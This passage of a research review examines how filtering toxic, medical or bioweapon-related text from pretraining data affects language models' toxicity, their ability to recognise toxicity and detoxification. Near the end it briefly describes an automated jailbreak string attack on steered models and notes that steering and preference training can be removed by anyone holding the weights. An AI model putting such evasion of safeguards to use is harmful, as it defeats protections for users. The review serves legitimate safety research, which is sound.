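A stricter filter leaves less text and less variety, which could make a model worse at everything. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the fall in question answering. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The inverse filter removed more of C4 than the 0.9 threshold (7.8% against 5.1%), yet it improved the model's question answering and identification, while the 0.9 threshold made both worse.

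Their experiments with quality filters, which removed much more data, support the same conclusion. These filters use the same quality classifier as the analysis of the Pile's domains, which scores documents from 0 (highest quality) to 1 (lowest). A normal quality filter drops documents that score above a threshold, and an inverse filter drops the highest-quality documents. The table compares three filters that each kept about three quarters of C4.

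| Documents removed | Data kept | Identification score | Generation score | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality (threshold 0.9) | 73.3% | +1.2 | +11.1 | +1.2 |
| Highest quality (inverse, 0.5) | 73.3% | −0.9 | +9.7 | −3.1 |
| Most toxic (threshold 0.5) | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |

Removing the same amount of text can raise or lower scores on both toxicity identification and question answering, depending on which text is removed. A still stricter quality filter kept only 45.6% of C4, and the model trained on that text gained 1.8% on toxicity identification and 0.7% on question answering.

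Filtering out toxic documents hurts performance partly because those documents also contain useful text. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores are 2.5 times as long as average, and they score higher for quality than documents with low toxicity. A document-level filter removes a long, well-written article along with its few offensive sentences. The drop in question answering fits this explanation, because it was largest for questions based on web pages (−4.4% at the 0.3 threshold) and Wikipedia (−3.8%), where knowing insults doesn't help.

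The same correlation makes the inverse toxicity filter weaker evidence that toxic text is valuable. If the least toxic documents also tend to be low quality, the filter is partly a quality filter, which could explain its gain in question answering. The gain in identification is harder to explain that way. A mild quality filter that removed a similar amount of text, 9.4%, raised question answering by 2.5% but lowered identification by 0.1%, while the inverse toxicity filter raised identification by 1.4%.

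Like the domain ablations, these experiments had no control that removed documents at random. The 0.3 threshold removes nearly 40% of the text, so some of the damage at that threshold may well come simply from having less text.

### Why quality filters raised both abilities

Removing low-quality text makes a model more toxic, perhaps because of what the filter keeps. The classifier measures resemblance to edited prose, and Longpre and colleagues found little difference in profanity, toxicity or sexual content between the documents it rated high and low. A quality filter is therefore not particularly likely to remove toxic text. Much of what it removes is probably advertising, repetitive text and unreadable pages, which the researchers say are abundant in Common Crawl. The model then trains on a higher proportion of connected prose, including prose in which people insult each other, and this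 could make it better at both recognising and continuing hostile passages.

This account is incomplete, because removing the *best* documents also raised toxic generation by 9.7% and made toxicity identification worse. The loss of text resembling Wikipedia could be responsible, as in the Pile experiment. Longpre and colleagues conclude only that a single measure of quality can't explain the pattern.

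The increase in toxic generation from quality filtering is also probably smaller than reported. Unfiltered C4 has two reported rates of toxic generation on identity prompts, 3.4% and 3.9%, and the quality results use the lower one as their baseline. With the higher baseline, the four quality filters raise toxic generation by roughly 3% to 6%, instead of 7% to 11%. On non-toxic prompts, both baselines are 41.8% and all the quality-filtered models scored higher, between 44.0% and 46.0%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

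### When there is text to spare

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for general ability. The team tested each cleaning step on models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens. They trained two small, fast classifiers on Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise explicit content. The classifiers scored individual sentences from web pages, and the filter deleted only the sentences that scored too high.

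They compared two thresholds. Filtering at 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, while filtering at 0.0004, which was meant to catch even slightly toxic sentences, removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Filtering improved performance on general benchmarks, and the stricter threshold generally did better. In the C4 experiments, by contrast, stricter filtering had made question answering worse.

Several differences could account for this. Deleting individual sentences keeps the rest of a long document. Dolma's web text runs to over two trillion tokens, so a model that trains on 150 billion can probably lose a third of the pool without repeating anything, whereas the C4 models trained repeatedly on what was left. That would support the idea that some of the loss in the C4 experiments came from a shortage of text. A threshold of 0.0004 is so low that it probably removes many sentences that no reader would call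 toxic, so it may act as a general cleaning rule. Soldaini and colleagues also tested their models without the fine-tuning that the C4 models received, and they did not report toxic generation or identification, so the experiment does not measure the trade-off between the two.

They used the looser threshold because they needed two to three trillion tokens. They had expected their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates to catch many of the same passages, but the filters overlapped very little, so each one removed more of the corpus. For later versions, they planned to start with more web text and filter it more strictly.

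They filtered Reddit more strictly, excluding 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums, posts marked as adult, and comments with fewer than three net votes. When Magnusson and colleagues trained models without Reddit, they therefore removed only this filtered selection, so their experiment is weak evidence about the effect of raw social media.

### Suppressing tokens instead of deleting documents

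A filter finds text that *looks* toxic, which isn't necessarily the text that teaches a model to write toxically. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to find the second kind with influence functions. For a training example *x* and some output of the model, the estimated influence is

influence of *x* = −(∇*f*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*x*).

Here *f* is the log-probability of the output and *L*(*x*) is the model's prediction error on *x*. The gradients ∇*f* and ∇*L*(*x*) show how each changes with the model's weights, and *H* corrects for the curvature of the training error. A large positive score means that giving *x* more weight in training would make the output more likely. The researchers averaged ∇*f* over thousands of toxic continuations from *RealToxicityPrompts* so that the score measured influence on toxic text in general.

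Their first attempt failed. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web pages, deleted the most influential documents and retrained it. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but the model became 21% worse at predicting text. Many of the documents rated most influential were full of common words and punctuation, which help a model write any kind of text.

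IF-Guide, the method they developed in response, makes four changes:

1. It subtracts each example's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones, which cancels out the common words.
2. It scores each token separately, so a few bad sentences don't condemn a whole document.
3. It starts with the documents that contain the most high-scoring tokens, and selects those tokens and their immediate neighbours until it reaches 2% of the corpus.
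4. It leaves the selected tokens in the text but penalises the model for predicting them.

The training error to be minimised is then

−Σ<sub>ordinary tokens</sub> log *P*(token) + λ Σ<sub>selected tokens</sub> log *P*(token),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to a token after reading the text before it. The first part is normal training. The second part grows when the model considers a selected token likely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which was 1 in the main experiments.

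Coalson and colleagues compared this with a word list and with a filter that removed examples scoring above 0.25 on Detoxify, the classifier they also used for grading. The table gives their results for a model with a billion parameters. The two toxicity columns show the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The first of these uses Detoxify's scores, and the second uses scores for the same continuations from a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity. Lower perplexity is better. The last column shows accuracy at guessing the final word of a story passage.

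| Training method | Toxic (Detoxify) | Toxic (second classifier) | Perplexity | Final-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Classifier filter | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.22 | 46.4% |

By Detoxify's scores, more than five times as many prompts had toxic continuations with the classifier filter as with IF-Guide. By the second classifier's scores, the ratio was 1.8, which is still a large difference. Detoxify was also used to select the toxic examples that guided IF-Guide, which gave IF-Guide an advantage on the first measure, so the second comparison is probably fairer.

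Most of IF-Guide's advantage over the classifier filter comes from the penalty. In a model with 410 million parameters, 57.5% of prompts led to toxic text without intervention, and 33.4% did with the classifier filter. When the researchers set λ to zero, so that training skipped the selected tokens without penalizing them, the figure was about 26%, compared with about 9% with the penalty. Influence scores therefore seem to identify harmful text somewhat better than a classifier does, and teaching a model *not* to predict that text works much better than only skipping it. Setting λ above 1 made training unstable, and the models repeated the same tokens endlessly.

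The two filters in this study also help show whether filtering does harm only by leaving less data, because Coalson and colleagues kept the amount of text constant by replacing every filtered example with clean text. After filtering, perplexity was slightly better in all four models they tested, but final-word accuracy fell in every case, by between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Filtering seems to do a small amount of harm that replacement text doesn't undo, at least for predicting stories.

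IF-Guide itself raised perplexity more, by 19% in the billion-parameter model and by 29% in another model of about the same size. Applying the method to models that had already been trained raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. The scoring is also slow. A billion-parameter model would take 145 hours to score a billion tokens on one high-end graphics processor. Using a much smaller model, along with other shortcuts, cut this to 7.5 hours, but the researchers say the method isn't yet practical for corpora of trillions of tokens.

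IF-Guide did not test whether its models could identify toxicity. A model trained this way still receives the selected tokens as context for what follows, so it might keep more of that ability than a model trained without them. In one experiment, the researchers computed the average difference between the model's internal activity on toxic and on harmless prompts, then added or subtracted that difference while the model generated text. Subtracting it from the IF-Guide model's activity made almost all of its output toxic, which suggests that the model had learned an internal signal for suppressing toxicity rather than failing to learn about it.

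### What developers have chosen

Developers have handled toxic text in different ways. The Pile's creators excluded some possible sources as too toxic or explicit before any filter ran. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's T5 used the C4 word list, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used Google's SafeSearch filter, and the open multilingual model BLOOM used simple rules against pornography.

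Soldaini and colleagues compiled what developers had disclosed about later models. OpenAI used word lists and its own classifiers to remove documents that violated its usage policies, including erotic content, from GPT-4's pretraining data. For PaLM 2, Google identified toxic text with Perspective and used control tokens, markers that indicate what kind of text follows. Meta appears not to have filtered Llama 2's pretraining data for toxicity, and dealt with toxic output in a later stage of training. Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing about Claude's training data.

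Based on their C4 results, Longpre and colleagues also recommend leaving toxic text in the training data and correcting the model afterwards. They argue that pretraining should prioritize toxicity identification, since instruction tuning and controls on a model's output can reduce toxic generation later. They cite Johannes Welbl and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that screening a model's output with a toxicity classifier reduced toxicity more than filtering the training data did.

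## Why does a model trained without toxic text recognise it less well?

Longpre and colleagues found that removing books or web pages from the training data made models worse at identifying toxic text, as did filtering out toxic documents. They fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing it, and the loss was small. No removal from the Pile lowered the average AUC by more than 1.7 points, and only the strictest filter on C4 lowered it much more. Given random pairs of one toxic and one harmless text, the model trained on the whole Pile ranks about 11.4% in the wrong order, compared with 13.1% for the model trained without Common Crawl. Every corpus still contained some toxic text, so the question is why a small loss remains after fine-tuning, even though all the models had some toxic text in their training data.

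There are four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Missing vocabulary: the model has rarely met slurs, slang and coded terms | The loss is largest on texts that use such terms, and explaining the terms repairs it |
| Poorly separated representation: the model has no distinct internal signal for toxicity | A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity does worse, even on texts in plain words |
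| Lost commentary: filters also remove text that discusses or condemns abuse | Keeping or adding commentary preserves identification, even without the abuse itself |
| Less data overall | Removing the same amount of any other text does as much harm |

More than one could be true. A model that doesn't know a slur, for example, will also represent sentences containing it badly.

### Less data overall

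Having less training text is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Longpre and colleagues' inverse toxicity filter and stricter quality filters also removed text from C4, yet toxicity identification improved.

More training on general text doesn't always help either. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested 84 versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, saved at successive stages of its pretraining. They trained a small classifier on top of each version and left the version itself unchanged. On seven hate-speech datasets, the second version usually scored best, and later versions did worse. They suggest that a model that hasn't yet fully absorbed edited English may handle the messy language of hate speech better.

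A shortage of text remains a plausible partial cause only for the strictest C4 filter, which removed nearly 40% of the corpus.

### A poorly separated representation

Li and colleagues proposed the explanation about internal representations and tested it most directly. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that a more toxic text lies further along a "toxicity" direction. A model has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues suspected that this overlap is worst for properties that are rare in the training data.

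They measure the overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If **v**<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length one, then

entanglement of *i* = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |**v**<sub>i</sub> · **v**<sub>j</sub>|.

This is the largest absolute cosine between the feature's direction and any other feature's. It is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

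Suppose a model represents three features, toxicity, politics and sport, in only two dimensions. If their lines are evenly spread, they are 60° apart, so every pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5 and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. Now suppose toxicity is at 90°, politics at 10° and sport at −10°. Toxicity is easier to distinguish in this arrangement, because its line is 80° from both of the others and its entanglement falls to 0.17. But politics and sport are only 20° apart, so their entanglement rises to 0.94.

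A feature is harder to detect when its direction overlaps with another feature's. If the toxicity and politics directions had a cosine of 0.9, a harmless political text would register 90% as strongly along the toxicity direction as an equally strong toxic text. A classifier could avoid this mistake by using only the part of the toxicity direction that is at right angles to the politics direction. But that part has a length of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so the classifier would lose more than half of the signal. With a cosine of 0.17, it would keep 98%. This might be why fine-tuning recovers most of the lost performance but not all of it. Labelled examples can teach a classifier which direction to use, but the signal along that direction is still weak.

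To test whether rare features are more entangled, Li and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial data. Three generators each cycled through the same four symbols by a different rule. Each generator produced four distinct sequences, which gave 12 features, and the model had only four dimensions to hold them. With these numbers, the highest entanglement among the 12 cannot be lower than

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43.

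The researchers varied how much data one generator contributed and trained ten models on each mixture. Features from the well-represented generators had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the rare generator were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as that generator's share of the data grew.

### From the toy model to 4chan

The same researchers tested the language models they had trained on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the corpus. These models use the architecture of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The researchers put four worked examples in the prompt and asked the model whether a text from ToxiGen was toxic, yes or no. They did not fine-tune the models on labelled data, so the test depends more directly on pretraining than Longpre and colleagues' does. Detection improved steadily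 as the share of 4chan posts rose.

The models with more 4chan data also trained on more text in total, but that probably explains little of the improvement, because their general abilities barely changed. MMLU scores rose slightly with a moderate share of 4chan, while average accuracy on eight other benchmarks was 52% without 4chan and 51% at the highest share. The models also don't seem to have simply become better at answering yes-or-no questions. On BoolQ, one of the eight benchmarks, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy was 58% without 4chan and between 50% and 57% with it.

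Li and colleagues then looked for the improvement inside the models. They compared a model trained on C4 alone with one whose training data was 25% 4chan. Each model has 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. For every head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts whether a text is toxic using only that head's activity at the end of the text. They used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen and held back a fifth to measure accuracy.

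The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 4chan (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. An interval that narrow would normally go with a much smaller p-value, so the two figures may come from different calculations. Both figures describe differences between heads in one pair of models. Heads in the same model are not independent, and neither figure shows how much the average would change if the researchers retrained both models with new seeds. The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which matters because attempts to steer a model away from toxic output work by adjusting the most informative heads.

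Li and colleagues also trained probes on a different set of toxic comments and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic items for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. This is weaker evidence, because the difference could easily be chance. Both lists also include neutral names for groups, "Gay" in one and "Jews" in the other, so both models may partly confuse toxicity with any mention of the people it targets.

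These results show that part of the improvement is already present before any fine-tuning, but not that reduced overlap caused it. A probe's accuracy measures how well the model distinguishes toxic from harmless text, so higher accuracy would follow from any of the four explanations. Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only in the toy models. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has or where most of them lie.

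*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support for the link between frequency and representation. It examines factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The more often two terms such as "France" and "Paris" occur together in the pretraining data, the more likely a model is to represent their relation in a simple linear way. This correlation holds throughout pretraining, but it concerns facts, and toxicity is a much vaguer property with no fixed pair of words to count.

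### Toxic text or forum text?

Li and colleagues used posts from a single forum, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, to represent toxic text in general. Adding these posts also adds political argument, internet slang and short, informal replies. Some of these could help a model judge ToxiGen's statements about minorities even if nobody on the board had been abusive.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separated toxicity from the style of a forum. They took the original OLMo 1B shortly before the end of its pretraining and repeated the last four billion tokens, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier scored every sentence in these documents. The researchers trained three models for each of several treatments:

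- One version trained normally on all the Reddit text, including the toxic sentences.
- Another trained only on the Reddit sentences that the classifier rated as clearly harmless.
- A "masked" version had all the Reddit text in view, but the researchers switched off the training signal for toxic and possibly toxic tokens. The model learned to predict the harmless words that came after an insult without learning to predict the insult.

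The researchers then trained linear probes on each model's last layer to classify comments from a separate dataset. Adding harmless Reddit text did not improve recognition over the original OLMo, although the model did learn about Reddit, with perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit posts falling from 18.8 to 17.2. Adding the toxic sentences did improve recognition. In a smaller set of runs, with one seed each, recognition kept improving as the researchers increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens.

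This is better evidence than the 4chan experiment that toxic text itself causes the difference. Every new model received the same total training, so neither a lack of data nor a lack of forum text can explain the result. The comparison is imperfect because the harmless version contained only 97 million Reddit tokens, compared with 212 million in the toxic one.

The masked version recognised toxicity better than the version with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues argue that a model has to understand a toxic passage to predict the harmless text that follows it. If so, much of what a model learns about abuse comes from its context, such as how people respond to it. Wang and colleagues also penalised models for predicting the most toxic tokens, much as IF-Guide does, and those models also did better than the ones with ordinary training. IF-Guide may therefore reduce a model's ability to recognise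 toxicity less than deleting the text would.

### Slang and coded language

Some hostile language is hard to recognise because outsiders don't know what the words mean. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. On Incels, "roping" means suicide and "going ER" means committing a mass murder that targets women, after the initials of a murderer. When they asked Llama 3.3, a large model from Meta, to explain a post containing both terms, it explained "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as extreme distress or rage.

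Seven models had to decide which of 3,050 candidate words per forum were in-group language, and experts provided the correct answers. The best model reached an F1 score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Incels slang is easier to identify partly because its users build many words from the same few pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score for Incels was 71.0%.

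Context made up for much of the missing knowledge. When Llama 3.3 defined Incels terms without examples, experts rated 44.7% of its definitions as correct. With ten posts that used the term, the figure rose to 90.3%. For Stormfront terms it reached only about 73.5%, probably because the forum uses more acronyms and symbols. Even many example posts are unlikely to reveal, for instance, that "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

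So models do lack some of the vocabulary, as this explanation requires. De Kock and colleagues suggest that developers' filters are partly responsible, but they did not compare models trained with and without filtering. Such terms are rare on the ordinary web and change quickly, so a model might not know them even if its training data were unfiltered.

The researchers tested what happens when a model is trained on more of this language. They took a smaller model, which its developers had already adapted to social media, and continued its pretraining on about nine million posts from each forum. They then fine-tuned it to rate how radical a text was. The extra pretraining raised its F1 score from 56.4% to 60.0%. It also improved hate-speech detection, with Stormfront posts helping the model detect hatred of immigrants and Incels posts helping it detect hatred of women. Learning each forum's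 vocabulary would explain this pattern well.

Shared slang would not explain another result. The radicalisation texts came mostly from jihadists and the far right, yet training on Incels posts alone raised the score by 3.2 points, as much as training on Stormfront posts alone. Something more general must have carried over. It could be a better ability to recognise hostility or just more practice with informal posts. We can't tell which, because the researchers had no comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary posts.

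Masud and colleagues' comparison of existing hate-speech classifiers also suggests that abusive text has no special advantage over other social media text as pretraining data. Three of the models they fine-tuned were of the same type but had different pretraining. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, HateBERT was BERT with further training on comments from offensive Reddit forums, and BERTweet was pretrained on 850 million tweets. Their best F1 scores on DynaHate were 75.6% for BERT, 77.0% for HateBERT and 78.3% for BERTweet. On ToxiGen they were 80.6%, 81.6% and 82.7%. On the other five datasets, the three models scored within 1.5 points of each other.

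This need not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that harmless forum text doesn't help, because BERTweet's tweets had not been filtered for abuse, far outnumbered the 1.5 million comments used to train HateBERT, and came from the same site as most of the test datasets. The comparison is more useful for judging the size of the effect. A model trained on books and Wikipedia scores within three points of models trained on Reddit or Twitter text, once all of them have also been trained on labelled examples.

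Chance could easily produce effects as large as those in the Pile experiment. When Masud and colleagues changed only the random seeds for BERT's pretraining and for the classifier on top, the F1 score varied from 62.5% to 66.0% on DynaHate, but by less than half a point on ToxiGen. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, too, DynaHate scores moved the most and ToxiGen scores barely changed. ToxiGen is about six times as large as DynaHate, so pretraining may matter less after fine-tuning on it.

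That pattern counts against the vocabulary explanation but doesn't refute it. ToxiGen's attacks often contain no rude words, so a model with gaps in its vocabulary should do fairly well on it, as these models did. But the humans who wrote DynaHate's examples were trying to fool a classifier, which they could do with an unfamiliar slur or a subtle sentence in plain English. A proper test would compare the loss on texts with and without coded terms.

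### Text that discusses or condemns abuse

A filter that removes abuse also removes some of the reporting, complaints, history lessons and moderators' explanations about it. These texts explain why something is offensive, so losing them could hurt a model's ability to recognise toxic text more than losing the insults does.

The results with 4chan and Reddit suggest that a model can learn to recognise toxic text without reading commentary on it. Adding posts from 4chan improved detection, even though a board known for abuse probably contains few careful explanations of what is wrong with it. However, neither experiment measured how much commentary the added text contained. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it could easily have been grouped with the toxic sentences.

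In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added commentary by using a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that the pages explain the harm. One original is a short caption for a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and how racism led to them. They produced about 100 billion tokens of such text. They also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why.

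In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used these datasets to train models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. Others were given a mixture that included the rewritten material, starting at the beginning of training, after 20% of it or after 60%. The researchers then trained linear probes to distinguish safe from unsafe web pages. The earlier a model had started on the rewritten material, the better the probes separated the two.

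This fits the idea that commentary helps, but Sam and colleagues changed several things at once. The separation was clearest in models trained with a special marker throughout harmful passages, which comes close to labelling those passages as harmful. Even without the marker, the refusal dialogues put harmful requests next to a statement that they are harmful. The probes also tested for a broad category of unsafe content that includes more than toxic language. A cleaner test would be to train a model on text filtered with Mendu and colleagues' classifier, which spares "topical" pages.

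### Filtering that leaves recognition intact

A model can still recognise a subject when filtering its training data has removed nearly everything it would have learned about that subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small have too few dangerous abilities to measure.

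Their filter works on single tokens. They trained a small classifier to judge from the surrounding words whether each token was medical, so that "virus" would count in an article on influenza but not in one on computer security. For one set of models, they left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the models to predict them. For another, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the models never saw it. They compared both with a filter that deleted whole documents. Only about half the tokens in the deleted documents were medical, so a document filter can remove a lot of unrelated text.

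With the medical tokens filtered out of its training data, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For the document filter, the figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Rathi and Radford then trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on a model trained on everything. The gap was largest for the smallest token-filtered models and shrank as the models grew. If toxicity worked the same way, large models trained without toxic text could still work well for moderation.

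The researchers suggest that toxicity may differ from subjects such as medicine because of its vocabulary. A model that has never trained on medical terms can easily recognise them as unfamiliar without knowing any medicine. Toxic text mostly consists of words that the model knows well from harmless text but has not seen in hostile combinations, so unfamiliarity is a poor guide to toxicity.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It found that filtering out text related to biological threats had a lasting effect in keeping that knowledge out of models. It suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can hardly guess, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. This speculation is about how models behave rather than what they recognise, but it rests on the same observation, that ordinary text already contains most of what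 toxic text is made of.

Rathi and Radford tested part of their explanation by training probes to distinguish medical papers on neurology from those on infectious disease. Both subjects were unfamiliar to the filtered models, so the probes could not use unfamiliarity to tell them apart. The token-filtered models did much worse than the model trained on everything, and also worse than the document-filtered model.

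Moderating content often requires this finer judgement. A slur can occur in an attack, in a victim's account of one or in a joke between friends, and a model that only detects that the word is rare will treat all three alike. Rathi and Radford ran the finer test only on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters. The deficit in telling medicine from everything else shrank as models grew, so the deficit on the finer test might shrink too. To find out whether the same holds for toxicity, researchers would need to filter abusive tokens from a corpus, train models of several sizes, and test how well they separate abusive uses of a slur from harmless ones.

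## Does removing harmful text make the finished model safer?

Whether removing harmful text makes the finished model safer seems to depend on what the text would have taught it. Filtering out text about biological threats leaves gaps in a model's knowledge that later training does not easily fill. Filtering out toxic text, however, can make the finished model more toxic. Li and colleagues found that models trained partly on 4chan were at first more toxic than models trained only on clean text, but less toxic after both were detoxified. In experiments with text about misbehaving AI, filtering helped, but adding examples of AI behaving well helped much more.

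### Detoxifying a model trained on 4chan

Almost all the results on toxic generation so far come from base models. Li and colleagues also tried several ways of making their models, trained on C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan, less toxic. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Perspective scored the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

One method, steering, uses the 30 attention heads that best distinguish toxic from harmless text. For each head, the researchers find the direction in its activity that separates the two. While the model generates text, they push each head's activity towards the harmless side by an adjustable amount.

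They also tried a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text, as well as supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both on general-purpose data. Any of these can damage a model's other abilities, so they measured its loss on ordinary web text (the average prediction error, where lower is better).

| Method | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: *RealToxicityPrompts* | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: *RealToxicityPrompts* | 10% 4chan: loss |
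|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

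Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. Weak steering reversed the order, cutting the ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 16.3 for the 4chan model but only from 41.4 to 36.3 for the clean model. It barely raised either model's loss.

Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.23 and the clean model's by only 0.12, so it is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss than at the same steering strength. On that basis, the 4chan model did clearly better on ToxiGen. It scored 8.2 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 19.8 with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88.

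On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the same comparison shows no advantage for the 4chan model, which scored 14.3 against the clean model's 13.3. At lower steering strengths it has a small advantage, reaching about 20 at a loss of 2.65, compared with 2.72 for the clean model. Li and colleagues studied these models with probes trained on ToxiGen texts. If the steering directions came from those probes, steering would be easier on ToxiGen, and the gain there would overstate the gain elsewhere.

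Preference training may matter more in practice, because it is a standard step in building an assistant. It barely changed the clean model, but it cut the 4chan model's score on *RealToxicityPrompts* from 46.1 to 13.0, and the two models ended with almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning left a gap of only about two points on either test. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to push away from toxic output. This fits the steering results, but the team did not report whether preference training works through the same representation.

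Adding more 4chan data made the finished model less toxic only up to a point. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose above that, although it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 with no 4chan, 33.9 at 5%, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. A curve this smooth is unlikely to be due to chance. The theory of overlapping representations doesn't predict the rise at higher shares, since the toxicity direction should only get clearer as toxic text becomes more common. Perhaps the base model's growing toxicity eventually outweighs the greater ease of removing it. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

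They also compared their approach with labelling text during pretraining, which resembles Google's use of control tokens in PaLM 2. One version labelled the text with a toxicity score, and the other with a sentence stating whether it was toxic. When prompted for non-toxic text, these models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, and 28.3 and 30.1 on *RealToxicityPrompts*. The 4chan model with weak steering did better on both tests and had a lower loss.

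A final test used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and on 38.5% against the 4chan model. This is weak evidence that toxic data makes a model more robust. The difference is 15 requests, and strong steering had damaged the 4chan model's general ability much more than the clean model's, so the 4chan model may have been worse at giving any coherent answer.

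All these benefits last only as long as the treatment does. Anyone with a model's weights can turn off the steering or fine-tune the model until the preference training wears off. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that preference training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it. Without the treatment, the 4chan model is the more toxic of the two.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

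Developers who publish their models' weights need safeguards that are hard to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could provide one. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, with or without documents related to biological threats. A language model had extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, and the stronger of two filters dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weaker filter differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, where a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some of them.

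The main test, WMDP-Bio, has multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions contain clues to their answers, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7% and the weakly filtered model 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over chance. In a harder version, where models rated each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models did no better than chance.

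General ability hardly changed. With the weak filter, the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and scores on three other benchmarks rose slightly.

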